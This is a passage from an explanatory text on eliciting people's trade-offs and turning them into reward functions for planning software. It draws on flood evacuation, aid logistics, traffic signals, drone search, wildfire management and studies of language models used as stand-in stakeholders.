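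In practice the analyst knows the choices and has to find the coefficients. For any trial set of coefficients, the formula gives the probability of each choice the manager made, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole series. If she chose Fast in both comparisons, the coefficients above give 0.55 × 0.83 = 0.46. A computer searches for the coefficients that make this product as large as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Two choices cannot determine three coefficients, so the manager needs to make many choices among plans whose attributes vary independently.

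The trade-offs are the ratios between coefficients. Dividing 0.3 by 0.006 gives 50 residents for an hour, as before. Multiplying each coefficient by its attribute's range gives 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, and dividing these by their total gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The overall size of the coefficients shows how predictable her choices are. If all three were twice as large, the trade-offs would be the same, but she would choose Fast over Corridor 96% of the time.

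The logit model also assumes that adding a third plan leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Suppose the planners add a near-copy of Fast in which the buses use a different bridge. The model predicts that the copy will take choices from both Assisted-first and Fast, but in reality it would mostly take them from Fast. It is therefore best to leave near-duplicates out of the questions.

People rarely have the patience to answer enough questions for a reliable estimate of their values. A common remedy is *hierarchical Bayes* estimation, which assumes that people's values follow a bell curve around a group average and estimates the average and each person's values together. Where someone's own answers leave a value uncertain, the estimate moves towards the group average. This allows shorter surveys, but each person's result partly reflects what the others chose.

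### What aid logisticians chose

Gralla used a choice experiment to find out what experienced logisticians want from a plan for delivering aid (main results in Gralla, Goentzel and Fine, 2014). The plans varied on five attributes, each with three levels. The attributes came from observing ten expert teams plan deliveries in a simulated emergency.

| Attribute | Levels | Importance to facilitators | Importance to students |
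|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requested cargo delivered | 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Priority by type of item | most urgent first; weighted mix; even mix | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Priority by location | most urgent first; weighted mix; even mix | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| When most deliveries arrive | days 1–3, 2–6, 4–7 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Cost for the week | $0.5m, $2.0m, $3.5m | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The scenario was the first week after a major earthquake in a cold, mountainous region. Shelter was the most urgent need, followed by health supplies, water and sanitation, and food, and some places had higher priority than others. Gralla left out cargo levels of 0% and 100% because respondents might reject any plan that delivered nothing, and priorities would not matter if a plan delivered everything.

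Each respondent first built an ideal plan by picking a favourite level of every attribute. The software then produced other plans by changing two or three attributes of that ideal. The respondent marked 18 of these, three at a time, as acceptable or unacceptable, and then chose the best of three plans up to nine times. Nobody had to answer more than 20 questions about plans, including practice and test questions. Gralla chose this method partly because it needs fewer questions than the analytic hierarchy process. That is true if respondents using the analytic hierarchy process have to compare levels as well as attributes, since five attributes take 10 pairwise comparisons and three levels within each take another 15.

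The respondents were 18 facilitators at a training course for logistics response teams, with an average of 11.7 years' experience. The thesis adds 12 master's students in humanitarian logistics, who averaged 8.3 years. An attribute's importance is the difference in value between its most and least preferred levels, divided by the sum of those differences across all five attributes. It therefore depends on the range of levels listed, as a swing weight does.

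The facilitators gave the most weight to the amount of cargo and the least to cost. They told Gralla that donors would provide whatever money was needed after a major emergency. Cost mattered about twice as much to the students, many of whom came from smaller organisations for which $3.5 million a week was an extraordinary sum. So even among experts, the weight given to cost may depend on who employs them.

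Both groups preferred a weighted mix to serving the most urgent needs first or treating everyone alike. Respondents pointed out that shelter without sanitation protects people from cold but not from disease, and that a little aid might do a lot of good in a less urgent place. A modeller who read the scenario's priority list as a strict order would have misrepresented these preferences.

A few people favoured more expensive plans because they could scale them down or redirect the money, and others favoured slower deliveries so that the people handing out aid could keep up. An analyst who had only the choices, without the conversations afterwards, might have discarded these answers as mistakes.

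To test the estimates, Gralla held back two questions and checked whether the model could predict the answers. On the first, in effect a choice between two plans, it predicted 89% of the facilitators' choices and 67% of the students', compared with 50% from guessing. On the second, with three plans, it predicted 53% and 42%, compared with 33%. For the 12 students, 42% means five correct predictions, when guessing would give four. With groups this small, only the 89% is clearly better than chance. The students also gave the same answer to a repeated two-way question only half the time, so their estimates are much less trustworthy than the facilitators'.

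The result is a *piecewise linear* utility function, made of straight segments that join the measured levels. Gralla built it from the facilitators' averages, treating them as a summary of individual preferences. Each additional percentage point of requested cargo delivered adds about 5.7 points of utility below 60% and about 2.6 above it. Each extra day of average delivery delay lowers utility by about 43 points up to 3.9 days and 37 beyond that. Each extra $1 million spent lowers it by 3 points up to $2 million and 20 points above that. For the two priority attributes, the function measures how far a plan falls short of the preferred mix. For locations, that mix is 70% of deliveries to urgent places and 30% to the rest.

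The facilitators would therefore accept a day's delay for about 7 more percentage points of cargo when little is getting through, but would want around 15 when most of it already is. The function can also rank plans differently than the attributes' importances would suggest. For example, suppose two plans have the same priorities. The first delivers 60% of the cargo, mostly on days 2 to 6, for $2 million, and the values of its levels add up to 20.4 − 6.1 + 8.8 = 23.1. The second delivers 80%, mostly on days 4 to 7, for $3.5 million, and its total is 73.3 − 39.1 − 21.7 = 12.5. The first plan scores higher even though it delivers less cargo, and cargo is the most important attribute.

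Gralla also offers a simpler version that uses the importances as weights in an ordinary weighted sum, but this can distort the trade-offs. In the thesis's example, the cargo measure runs from 0% to 100%, while the importance of 0.33 applies to the range from 40% to 80%. If modellers spread that weight over the full range, each percentage point of cargo counts for only 40% of what it should. They would need to rescale the weight first, or use the utility function and stay within the levels that the logisticians saw.

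### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

The software in Gralla's survey adapted its questions to each person by staying close to their ideal plan. *Adaptive elicitation* goes further and picks each question by how much the answer is likely to add to what is known about the person's preferences. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) built such a system for choosing one plan from a large precomputed set, in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*.

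The system uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate how much the person would like each plan and how uncertain that estimate is. After every answer, it updates both and selects the plan with the highest *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which a plan would beat the best one so far, counting zero when it would not. Suppose the flood town had many more plans and the best so far scored 65 for the manager. A plan with an estimated score of 63 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of about 0.2. For a plan with an estimate of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, it is about 3.8, so the manager sees that plan next, even though its estimate is lower. This rule is designed to find a good plan quickly, so the system asks few questions about plans she would never choose. The analyst may therefore learn little about how she values those plans.

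Zintgraf and colleagues also restricted the questions to achievable plans, to avoid raising false hopes. They further reduced the number of questions by assuming that more of a good thing is never worse. The system starts by guessing that all objectives count equally, then drops that guess after the first few answers because, in simulations, it helped early on but hindered the system later.

One study compared several ways of asking. In pairwise questions, the person compares their current favourite with one new plan. In ranking questions, the person places each new plan in a ranked list of all the plans seen so far. In simulations with artificial users, ranking generally found better plans than pairwise questions after the same number of questions. The study also had 50 people recruited online work through sets of job offers for one minute with each method. They answered about 15 pairwise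 questions but only 8 to 10 ranking questions, and the two methods produced results of similar quality. More people preferred ranking, but slightly more also said it took too much effort.

The city of Amsterdam, which wanted to tune its traffic signals, then tried the system. Engineers had simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings and measured 11 objectives, all delays or queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Of these settings, 75 were Pareto-efficient. Two of the city's experts each used both methods until they were satisfied.

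| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | pairwise | ranking |
| Pairwise questions and time | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions and time | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and needed fewer questions with it, but each spent longer on the method they used first, so the times don't show which is quicker. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions. This is mildly encouraging for ranking, although two experts with different priorities have no reason to agree. Nobody knows their true preferences, so the trial couldn't establish whether either found the best setting. It showed that a specialist can search 75 options on 11 objectives in a few minutes without giving any weights. The analytic hierarchy process would have taken 55 comparisons just to weight the objectives.

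### Reading an operator's priorities from a map

In a search-and-rescue operation, the operator may not have time to answer questions. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, tested a system that lets operators tell a search drone what matters by marking a map. They can place points to visit or avoid, name priority features, such as trails, or sketch an area and add an instruction such as "Go West of the Field". The operator volunteers this information rather than answering questions chosen by the system, then looks at a map of the resulting values and corrects it.

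The map is a grid, and each cell's reward is a weighted sum of its features. These include how close it is to trails, roads, buildings, streams, lakes and tree cover, as well as any areas the operator has drawn. The system infers the weights, starting with a highly uncertain weight of about zero for each standard feature and a high positive weight for any feature the operator has prioritized. It then updates the weights using the points the operator places on the map. It does this with a logistic formula like the one for choices, in which a cell with a higher reward is more likely to get a "visit" point. The system also allows a 10% chance that the operator meant the opposite of any point.

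Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, planned a search for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. Ray and colleagues compared their system with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. In this study, the examples were flight paths the experts drew. Ray and colleagues' system computed the weights in 1.74 seconds, compared with 13.97 seconds for inverse reinforcement learning, and needed less than 2% as many map points.

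It is less clear whether the inferred rewards matched what the experts wanted. When the experts chose between pairs of flight paths, the system's choices matched theirs 57% of the time, against 49% for inverse reinforcement learning, a difference that could easily be chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's overlap with the experts' own ranking of map features was 0.43, against 0.39 for inverse reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. The system had a significantly lower error when experts rated 21 individual locations, but that measure divides each error by the method's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a higher uncertainty estimate lowers the measured error. Some of the mismatch arose because several experts cared about peaks and ridges, which were not among the system's features.

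The 1.74 seconds also don't include the operator's time. One expert placed six points and another 190, and one revised the inputs 17 times. Most of the experts had spent less than an hour learning the system, and no aircraft flew. The experiment is good evidence that a few marks on a map can replace a set of drawn flight paths, but it doesn't show that the result is accurate enough to direct a real search without someone checking it.

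### Months ahead or minutes

A town preparing months before the flood season has time to interview each responsible person. Swing weighting is the best method to start with because it is quick and accounts for the ranges explicitly. The analyst can then ask indifference questions about the trade-offs that separate the leading plans, such as hours against assisted residents for Fast and Assisted-first. The analytic hierarchy process adds little because its main advantage is the consistency check, and an indifference question tests a doubtful trade-off more directly.

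A choice survey makes more sense when planners want to hear from hundreds of residents, since nobody has to interview them one by one, but it needs preparation. Gralla tested the survey on small groups over several rounds and rewrote it until people stopped reporting confusion.

Whichever method the town uses, it should keep the exchange rates on file as well as the weights. The plans available on the day will have different ranges from those in the interviews, so the weights could be badly wrong by then. A rate such as 50 residents for an hour can still be used, at least within the range of levels the manager had in mind.

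Once the river is rising, a manager has only minutes to decide, too little time to work out their values from scratch. Software can score the available plans with the stored trade-off rates and show the manager the best few to rank. The Amsterdam experts managed a similar task in two to six minutes, but they worked from completed simulations and had no emergency to run. Marking a map suits narrower decisions, such as where a drone should look first. An operator can safely revise those every few minutes, but the rate for trading residents against hours should come from the earlier interviews.

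## Checking whether the answers express stable values

A stored rate such as 50 residents for an hour is useful only if the manager would give much the same rate next week, or in answer to a differently worded question. If she had never weighed hours against residents before the interview, she has to work out a value on the spot, and the listed ranges, the wording and the order of the options can all influence it. Decision researchers call such preferences *constructed*. They can still be useful, since people often need to think a trade-off through before they have a view on it. But the analyst has to check that the answers depend on what happens to the town and not on details of the interview.

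### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the planners rule out every plan slower than 10 hours and the analyst asks the manager for her weights again. Evacuation time now runs from 6 to 10 hours instead of 6 to 14, and the other ranges stay the same. Calculated as before, the improvement in time is now worth 30 points, the same as the one for residents, and road access is still worth 10. The consistent weights are therefore:

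30 / 70 = 0.43, 30 / 70 = 0.43, 10 / 70 = 0.14

If she instead repeats her old weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, four hours are worth 60 points. An hour is then worth 100 assisted residents rather than 50, although her view of the flood hasn't changed.

This can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose a version of Fast takes 8 hours instead of 6 and moves 320 residents who need help instead of 200. At the manager's real rate, the two extra hours are as bad as moving 100 fewer residents, but the plan moves 120 more, so she should prefer it. With the old weights, the two hours count as 200 residents, so the software would choose the original Fast.

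People usually make this mistake because they answer a question about importance in general. Fischer (1995) tested this in two experiments and found that weights did not respond to the range when people rated importance directly. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights from the analytic hierarchy process and from direct ratios are significantly less sensitive to the range than swing weights and trade-off weights.

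However, drawing attention to the range may not be enough. *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis* (Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen, 2023) tested a game that made the ranges more noticeable. The 174 participants did not adjust their weights sufficiently in either the game or the ordinary version, and Aubert and colleagues call the bias unresolved.

An analyst can detect insufficient adjustment by asking for the weights under two different ranges. If the manager lowers her weight for time only from 0.6 to 0.52, she has made about half of the necessary adjustment. The analyst should then calculate the weights from an exchange rate she has confirmed, instead of asking her to adjust them. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* proposes using fixed scales that do not depend on the plans available. The town might always score evacuation time from 0 to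 24 hours, so that dropping a slow plan would not change the weights. However, the manager would have to judge a 24-hour improvement that no real plan offers.

### Splitting an objective

The Eaton fire showed that planners have good reason to count care-home residents separately from people who need help in their own houses. But splitting an objective into two items often raises the total weight people give it. One likely cause is *equalizing bias*, which *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* describes as a tendency to give different attributes the same weight. Someone who spreads points fairly evenly over a list will give more to an objective that appears on it twice.

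Suppose half of the 200 additional residents live in care homes and half in their own houses. The manager originally gave 100 points to time, 50 to residents and about 17 to road access. When the two groups of residents are listed separately, she gives 100 to time, 40 to each group and 20 to access. Her weights are now 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so residents who need help have a combined weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Assisted-first now beats Fast by 65 to 55, whereas Fast originally won by 65 to 60.

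The analyst can catch this by comparing the combined weight with the weight the manager gave before the split. To correct it, the analyst can simply ask her to weigh all the residents as one improvement and then divide that weight between the two groups. But if the longer list reminded her of people she had forgotten, the higher figure may be the better one, and she may want to revise her original answer instead.

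It's hard to say how large this effect is in a real planning meeting. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert reviewed the research on biases in this kind of analysis and found that most of it was 15 to 30 years old. The findings on biases from how analysts structure the objectives came mostly from laboratory experiments.

### Framing

The manager might have to choose between a plan that would certainly move 300 of the town's 400 residents who need help and one with an even chance of moving all 400 or only 200. The analyst can describe the certain plan as moving 300 people or as leaving 100 behind. People tend to prefer certainty when they hear about gains and to gamble when they hear about losses. If the manager picks the certain plan under one description and the gamble under the other, the analyst can learn little from either answer about how she values residents.

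The way a choice is presented also affects experienced professionals. *Estimating US federal wildland fire managers' preferences toward competing strategic suppression objectives* (Calkin, Venn and colleagues, 2012) summarises an earlier study by Wilson and colleagues of US Forest Service fire managers. The managers chose safe options more often when the consequences were presented as gains, and were more inclined to fight a fire when the survey presented that as the default. They also preferred reducing short-term risk to reducing long-term risk.

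The analyst can avoid some of this by giving both figures together ("moves 300 and leaves 100") and by not telling the manager which plan the town used last year. For the few trade-offs that decide between the leading plans, asking both versions of the question some days apart is worthwhile. If the answers conflict, the analyst should show the manager both and let her resolve the difference.

### Answers that change on repetition

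People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this with decisions about who should receive a kidney. Participants made the same pairwise choices in ten separate sessions, and some of their answers changed. The researchers warn that AI tools built on such answers may make decisions that conflict with the moral values of the people they are supposed to represent.

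A certain amount of change is harmless. In the logit model from the manager's choice experiment, she picks Fast over Assisted-first 55% of the time. If she answers that question twice, the chance of two different answers is

2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.50

She considers the plans almost equally good, so she would lose little by choosing either one. The model predicts that she picks Fast over Corridor 83% of the time, so the chance that she answers differently when asked twice is 0.28. If she changed her answer on that pair half the time as well, the model would be overconfident about her values. Repeating a question is therefore most informative when the model predicts a clear winner.

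How the analyst should handle inconsistent answers depends on how they change. Changes in both directions look like noise, which more questions will average out. If the later answers all move the same way, the manager has probably learned something, and the analyst should ask what it was and use the later answers. If she often reverses choices that should be easy, she may not have understood the attributes, and more questions of the same kind won't help.

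### What fire managers expect to do and what they prefer

People can also answer what looks like the same question differently as employees and as experts. Calkin and colleagues designed a survey to separate the two kinds of answer. In March 2009 they emailed 2,054 US federal fire managers and got 583 completed surveys, a response rate of 28.4%. About 85% of the respondents worked for the Forest Service, and about 38% were agency administrators, the senior officials who set the strategy for a fire.

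Each respondent saw three imaginary fires in extreme fire weather, with a map of where each might spread in the next 14 days. The fires threatened 5 or 30 homes and a valuable watershed. Each fire had four choice sets of three strategies, for 12 sets in all. The strategies differed in what they protected, their chance of success, how long the fire would last, the crews' exposure to danger, and cost ($0.2 million to $15 million).

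In every choice set, the managers named an *expected* strategy and a *preferred* strategy, which could be the same. The expected strategy was the one that "best meets community, agency leadership and political expectations" and conforms with federal policy. The preferred strategy was the one they believed would have the best long-term results if they ignored those expectations. Calkin and colleagues fitted one logit model to the expected choices and another to the preferred choices. A positive coefficient on a quantity means that managers were more likely to choose a strategy as that quantity rose.

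| One more unit of | Expected | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Home value saved, on average ($1 million) | +0.881 | +0.404 |
| Protection of the watershed from severe fire | +1.225 | +0.570 |
| Protection of the watershed from moderate fire | +0.783 | +0.037 (not significant) |
| Duration (1 day) | −0.026 | −0.007 |
| Cost ($1 million) | +0.086 | −0.104 |

Cost has opposite signs in the models of managers' expected and preferred choices. If two strategies were identical except that one cost $10 million more, the models predict that managers would expect to choose the expensive one 70% of the time but would prefer it only 26% of the time. In choice sets that also offered monitoring the fire without suppressing it, managers expected to choose monitoring 6.4% of the time and preferred it 33.9% of the time.

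One possible reason is that spending a lot may help protect managers from blame. If a fire escapes and does damage, they can argue that it escaped despite a great effort. The money also often comes from emergency funds, so spending it doesn't reduce what they have for other work. The conflict was weaker for agency administrators, who have more control over the strategy, and cost had no clear effect on their expected strategy.

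The positive cost coefficient is uncertain because it may depend on how the model treats risk. Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making*, analysed the expected answers from the same 583 people and got negative cost coefficients, −0.026 and −0.036, in their two models. Calkin and colleagues had assumed that managers respond in proportion to the average loss a strategy prevents. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues allowed for other responses to risk, and their models fitted the choices better. So the managers may not have favoured spending for its own sake. The difference over monitoring is stronger evidence of outside pressure because it is a count of answers and doesn't depend on a model.

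A reward function should copy the expected answers if the software is meant to predict what managers will do. Software that recommends plans shouldn't use those answers without changes, because a cost coefficient of +0.086 would make it always recommend the more expensive of two otherwise identical strategies.

The preferred answers are a better starting point, but they have two problems. They were much harder to predict, either because managers' personal views vary more or because it is difficult to answer from two points of view at once. The question also told managers to ignore the community, which excluded residents' wishes along with political pressure. Residents who want their homes defended are stakeholders, so a manager who considers their wishes isn't just avoiding blame.

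The analyst can separate these motives by asking a manager why the two answers differ. If the manager says that residents care about something the preferred strategy neglects, that concern belongs in the reward function, preferably with a weight that comes from the residents. If the manager fears an inquiry, the manager needs better backing from the agency, and the analyst should leave that fear out of the reward function.

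Neither set of answers is a good guide to valuing crew safety. Federal policy puts firefighter and public safety first, yet crews' exposure had only small and inconsistent effects on the choices. In their expected strategies, managers even slightly favoured more person-days on the fire line. Calkin and colleagues suggest that managers may have believed safety procedures would prevent accidents however long crews were exposed. A reward function fitted to these answers would barely penalise sending more people to the fire.

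### How the managers weighed risk

Wibbenmeyer and colleagues wanted to know whether managers respond to a risk in proportion to the average loss it implies. One of their models converts each stated probability p into the weight it seems to have in the managers' choices:

π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For the probability that the fire would reach the homes, the estimate of γ was about 0.20. This turns a probability of 25% into a weight of 0.34 and a probability of 75% into a weight of 0.46, so tripling the probability raises the weight by only about a third. The number of homes had a similarly weak effect. Losing 30 homes counted for only about 1.27 times as much as losing 5.

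Together, these distortions are large. Without protection, a 75% risk to 30 homes means an average loss of 22.5 homes, and a 25% risk to 5 homes means an average loss of 1.25. The first loss is 18 times the second, but it carried only about 1.7 times the weight in the model. An agency that acted on these preferences would send too many crews to minor fires and too few to dangerous ones.

Part of this may come from the survey's design. All three strategies in a choice set dealt with the same fire, so managers may have concentrated on their differences and paid little attention to the map. They were more sensitive to a strategy's chance of success, which did differ. For the watershed, however, they favoured a 50% chance of success over a 75% chance, which is hard to interpret as a value of any kind. Switching to the preferred answers wouldn't solve the problem, because Wibbenmeyer and colleagues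 found that those answers gave highly inconsistent results on risk.

A safer approach is to ask managers how bad each outcome would be if it happened and to take the probabilities from a fire or flood model. In the flood town, the manager can say how much an hour without road access to the hospital matters, while hydrologists estimate how likely the road is to flood. If she wants to be more cautious than those probabilities imply, she can say so, and others can question it.

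### Choosing for oneself and choosing for the town

Evacuation surveys are another possible source of values. Borowski and Stathopoulos (2022), in *Protection or Peril of Following the Crowd in a Pandemic-Concurrent Flood Evacuation*, surveyed 600 people in six US states in summer 2020 and kept 586 responses. Respondents imagined that they had two hours to leave an area with a five-mile radius. They could stay at home or choose one of three rides, which differed in price, walking distance, waiting time, travel time and whether they would share the vehicle with a stranger. The survey also told them what proportion of their friends and relatives had chosen each option.

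On average, people were more likely to leave if those close to them were leaving, but less likely to choose the same ride. A higher flood threat weakened both effects. These findings help predict how many people will respond to a warning and how many seats they will fill. They don't show how the town should divide its buses, because nobody had to consider a neighbour who would go without one.

The same person can reasonably answer the two questions differently. A resident might pay to avoid sharing a car with a stranger during a pandemic and still want the town to fill every seat. Calkin and colleagues cite a long line of work in economics suggesting that people have different preferences as consumers and as citizens. Prices are also a problem because richer households can offer more money to save ten minutes, so a planner who added up the offers would give their time more weight.

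A question used to set a planner's reward function should therefore ask what the town ought to do. The analyst could ask residents to choose a plan for the whole town without knowing which household would be theirs. The evacuation survey is still useful because planners need to predict what people will do under each plan. If half the residents would refuse a shared vehicle, a plan that relies on shared vehicles will move fewer people than intended.

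### Language models as stand-ins

Interviews take time, so some researchers have tried replacing the people interviewed with language models, the technology behind chatbots. The analyst tells the model to answer as a member of a group, such as patients or doctors, and treats its answers as that group's values. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested how reliable such answers are in two healthcare problems.

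The first problem was scheduling appointments at a clinic. A small model played three staff members, responsible for patient intake, treatment and scheduling, and rated from 1 to 9 how important idle time, overtime and patients' waiting time were. The ratings were sensible at first. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, all three roles rated waiting as more important, and in all 12 comparisons each role gave its own concern more weight than the others did.

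Boresta and colleagues then had the simulated staff see one another's ratings and revise their own over three rounds. When the staff exchanged only numbers, the expected difference between roles remained clear in 3 of the 12 comparisons and reversed in 6. When they also exchanged arguments, it remained clear in 1 and reversed in 3. They didn't reliably reach agreement either, and under the description with high overtime, their weights ended up further apart than before. A fixed rule that moved each rating towards the average preserved all 12 differences, as it must by construction. A planner who used this kind of discussion to represent a town's stakeholders could lose the differences that were the reason to include more than one.

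In the second problem, two larger models played a patient, a physician and an operations manager. They chose between ways of running an emergency department that traded waiting time against the opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Boresta and colleagues fitted a choice model to some of the answers and used it to predict others. The choice model correctly predicted between 85% and 90% of the held-out choices of the smaller of the two models, exactly as many as a rule that always predicted the first option on the list.

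In other checks, the order of the options also affected the models' choices. When one option was better on both counts, the smaller model chose the worse one in 6 of 30 cases, and in all six the better option came second. The larger model always chose the better option. But when the choice involved a real trade-off, it picked the same option in both orders for only 29% to 61% of the pairs, depending on the role. Repeating the questions in the same order would have missed this, because both models gave the same answer to 75% to 90% of those repeats. Boresta and colleagues chose their conditions for evidence of a genuine trade-off after seeing the results, and only the larger model in the roles of patient and operations manager met them all.

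They also examined whether uncertainty about the weights affected decisions. For each case, they calculated a robust choice, the option with the best worst-case score across all plausible weights. It differed from the choice based on average weights in 10 of 16 clinic comparisons and 5 of 6 in the emergency department. In one clinic case, the choice based on average weights had 27 more minutes of waiting than the robust choice, but 10 fewer minutes of idle time and 10 fewer minutes of overtime.

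The emergency-department figure depends on comparing the robust choice with the one based on the average of many re-estimated weights. When the comparison was instead with the choice based on the weight that best fits the answers, the robust choice differed in only three of six cases, all with the smaller model. In two of those three, the plausible weights ranged from 0 to 1, so the simulated stakeholder's answers had no influence on the robust choice. This is a good reason not to rely on robust optimisation to correct for bad answers.

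These were fairly small models, and more capable ones may be less sensitive to order. But consistent answers could still be wrong about what patients want. Boresta and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with those of real patients or staff, and they do not claim that the two would match.

Using a language model is easier to justify when it acts for one person who can correct it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people described their priorities in ordinary language and ranked some of the options themselves. The tasks included choosing a flight and an exam timetable from 4,938 candidates. A language model then searched for the best option, and the researchers checked its choice against the person's ranking. Its choices were generally as good as or better than those of comparison methods such as weighting every attribute equally. One version, which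 turned the description into a weighted sum, could do worse when the person's ranking didn't fit such a sum. In the flood town, a model might use the manager's description to find a few promising plans among thousands, provided she ranks those few herself.

### A short checklist

Before the manager's weights go into any software, the analyst should run these checks:

- **Repeats.** Ask some of the questions again on another day, with the options in the opposite order. Include a pair with a clear predicted winner and a pair in which one plan is worse on everything.
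- **Held-out choices.** Keep about eight two-way choices out of the estimate and see how many it predicts. Guessing gets seven or more right less than 4% of the time. Compare the result with a crude rule too, such as always picking the first option or the fastest plan.
- **Trade-offs read back.** When reading the manager her rate of 50 residents for an hour, ask whether she would give the same rate with a different range of times, and whether she is speaking for herself, her agency or the town. If she can't settle on a figure, record a range. With her other trade-offs unchanged, Fast beats Assisted-first as long as an hour is worth more than about 42 residents, so a range of 45 to 60 would leave the choice alone and a range of 35 to 60 would not.

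## Turning stated trade-offs into a reward function

Once the manager's weights have passed these checks, the analyst needs a formula that combines a plan's three scores into one. So far the town has used a weighted sum, which is right only under certain conditions. Changing the formula can affect the choice of plan as much as changing the weights.

### When scores can be added

The additive function is

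score = w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + w3 × v3

where each v is the plan's score on an attribute and each w is that attribute's weight. For plans with known outcomes, the trade-off between any two attributes must not depend on the third, a condition that decision analysts call *mutual preferential independence*.

A flood can break this condition. Suppose ambulances can fetch residents the buses missed, but only while the hospital road is open. With 24 hours of access, the manager might accept an extra hour of evacuation time only if it put 100 more residents on the buses, because ambulances could collect many of them anyway. With 4 hours of access, 20 more might be enough. No set of weights can produce both answers, because when two plans have the same road access, that access adds the same amount to both scores and cannot affect the comparison. The simplest remedy is to change the attribute. The town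 could count every resident who needs help and reaches a safe place, whether by bus or by ambulance.

Uncertainty requires a stricter condition, because the software then averages a plan's scores over the outcomes that might occur. Compare two plans that take equally long:

- **Plan X** has an even chance of moving 400 residents with 24 hours of road access, or 200 residents with 4 hours.
- **Plan Y** has an even chance of moving 400 residents with 4 hours of road access, or 200 residents with 24 hours.

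Both plans have the same odds on each attribute, so an additive reward function gives them the same average score whatever the weights. But the manager may well prefer Y because it rules out the outcome in which 200 residents are stranded and ambulances soon cannot reach them.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a multiplicative function that can express this preference:

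1 + K × u = (1 + K × k1 × u1) × (1 + K × k2 × u2) × (1 + K × k3 × u3)

Here u is the overall score, and u1, u2 and u3 are the scores on the attributes, all from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number k1 is the overall score of an outcome with the first attribute at its best level and the others at their worst. To find k1, the analyst asks the manager to choose between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives either the best level on everything or the worst level on everything. The analyst varies the chance of winning until she is indifferent between the two, and that chance is k1. The analyst then chooses K so that the best level on everything scores 1.

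If the three k's add up to 1, K is zero and the function is additive. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative and the attributes can partly substitute for each other. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the attributes complement each other, as a generator and its fuel do.

Since X and Y take equally long, the manager can compare them on two attributes, which shortens the formula to

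u = k1 × u1 + k2 × u2 + K × k1 × k2 × u1 × u2

Suppose she gives 0.7 to residents and 0.5 to road access. When both are at their best, the last term must be −0.2 to bring the total to 1. Plan X then averages (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and plan Y averages (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. Swing weights alone would not have revealed her preference for plan Y, because the analyst always scales them to add up to 1.

The multiplicative function does not solve the ambulance problem, however. If two plans have the same road access, the third bracket is the same for both, so it cannot change which is better. If the analyst can't redefine the attributes, the formula needs a separate interaction term for each pair of attributes, and the manager has to answer more questions.

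### A plan that no weights can select

A weighted sum has another limitation, even when the attributes don't interact. It can never choose Phased. Let a, b and c be the weights for evacuation time, residents and road access, which add up to 1. The scores are:

- Fast = 100a + 50c
- Assisted-first = 50a + 100b
- Corridor = 50b + 100c
- Phased = 45a + 45b + 45c = 45

The scores of Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor add up to 150a + 150b + 150c = 150, so they average 50 under any weights. At least one of them must therefore score 50 or more, which is higher than Phased, which always scores 45.

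Yet Phased is Pareto-efficient, and a sensible person could want it because it avoids the worst listed level on every criterion. If an analyst varied the weights and showed the manager the highest-scoring plan each time, the manager would never see Phased.

Learning systems that use weighted rewards have the same problem. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that learning from several rewards with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with their weighted sum as the single reward. If these four plans were a system's only options, an engineer could keep retraining it with new weights and never get Phased.

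### Making low scores count for more

To select Phased, the function has to value a rise from 0 to 45 more than a rise from 55 to 100. A *concave* function does this because each extra point adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. With equal weights, the totals are

Phased: √45 + √45 + √45 = 20.1

Fast: √100 + √0 + √50 = 17.1

Assisted-first and Corridor also get 17.1, so Phased wins. It would still win with a gentler curve than the square root. The square root raises scores to the power 0.5 and a straight line to the power 1, and Phased wins with any power up to about 0.81.

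One reason for a curve is that people often gain less from each further improvement in an attribute. That effect belongs in the attribute's value function.

*Prioritarianism* gives a moral reason. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone with 10 points of well-being has a stronger claim to a 10-point gain than someone with 80. A prioritarian doesn't value equality for its own sake, so they would never choose delivery plan B, which closed the gap between the shelters but gave every shelter less than plan C.

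Prioritarianism is about people, though, not attributes. A score of 0 for residents moved means that 200 people who need help are still in their homes, which is a good reason to give extra weight to the first improvements. A score of 0 for evacuation time means a 14-hour evacuation, which might inconvenience many people without being a catastrophe for anyone. The argument applies more directly to scores for the well-being of different groups, where it concerns fairness between them.

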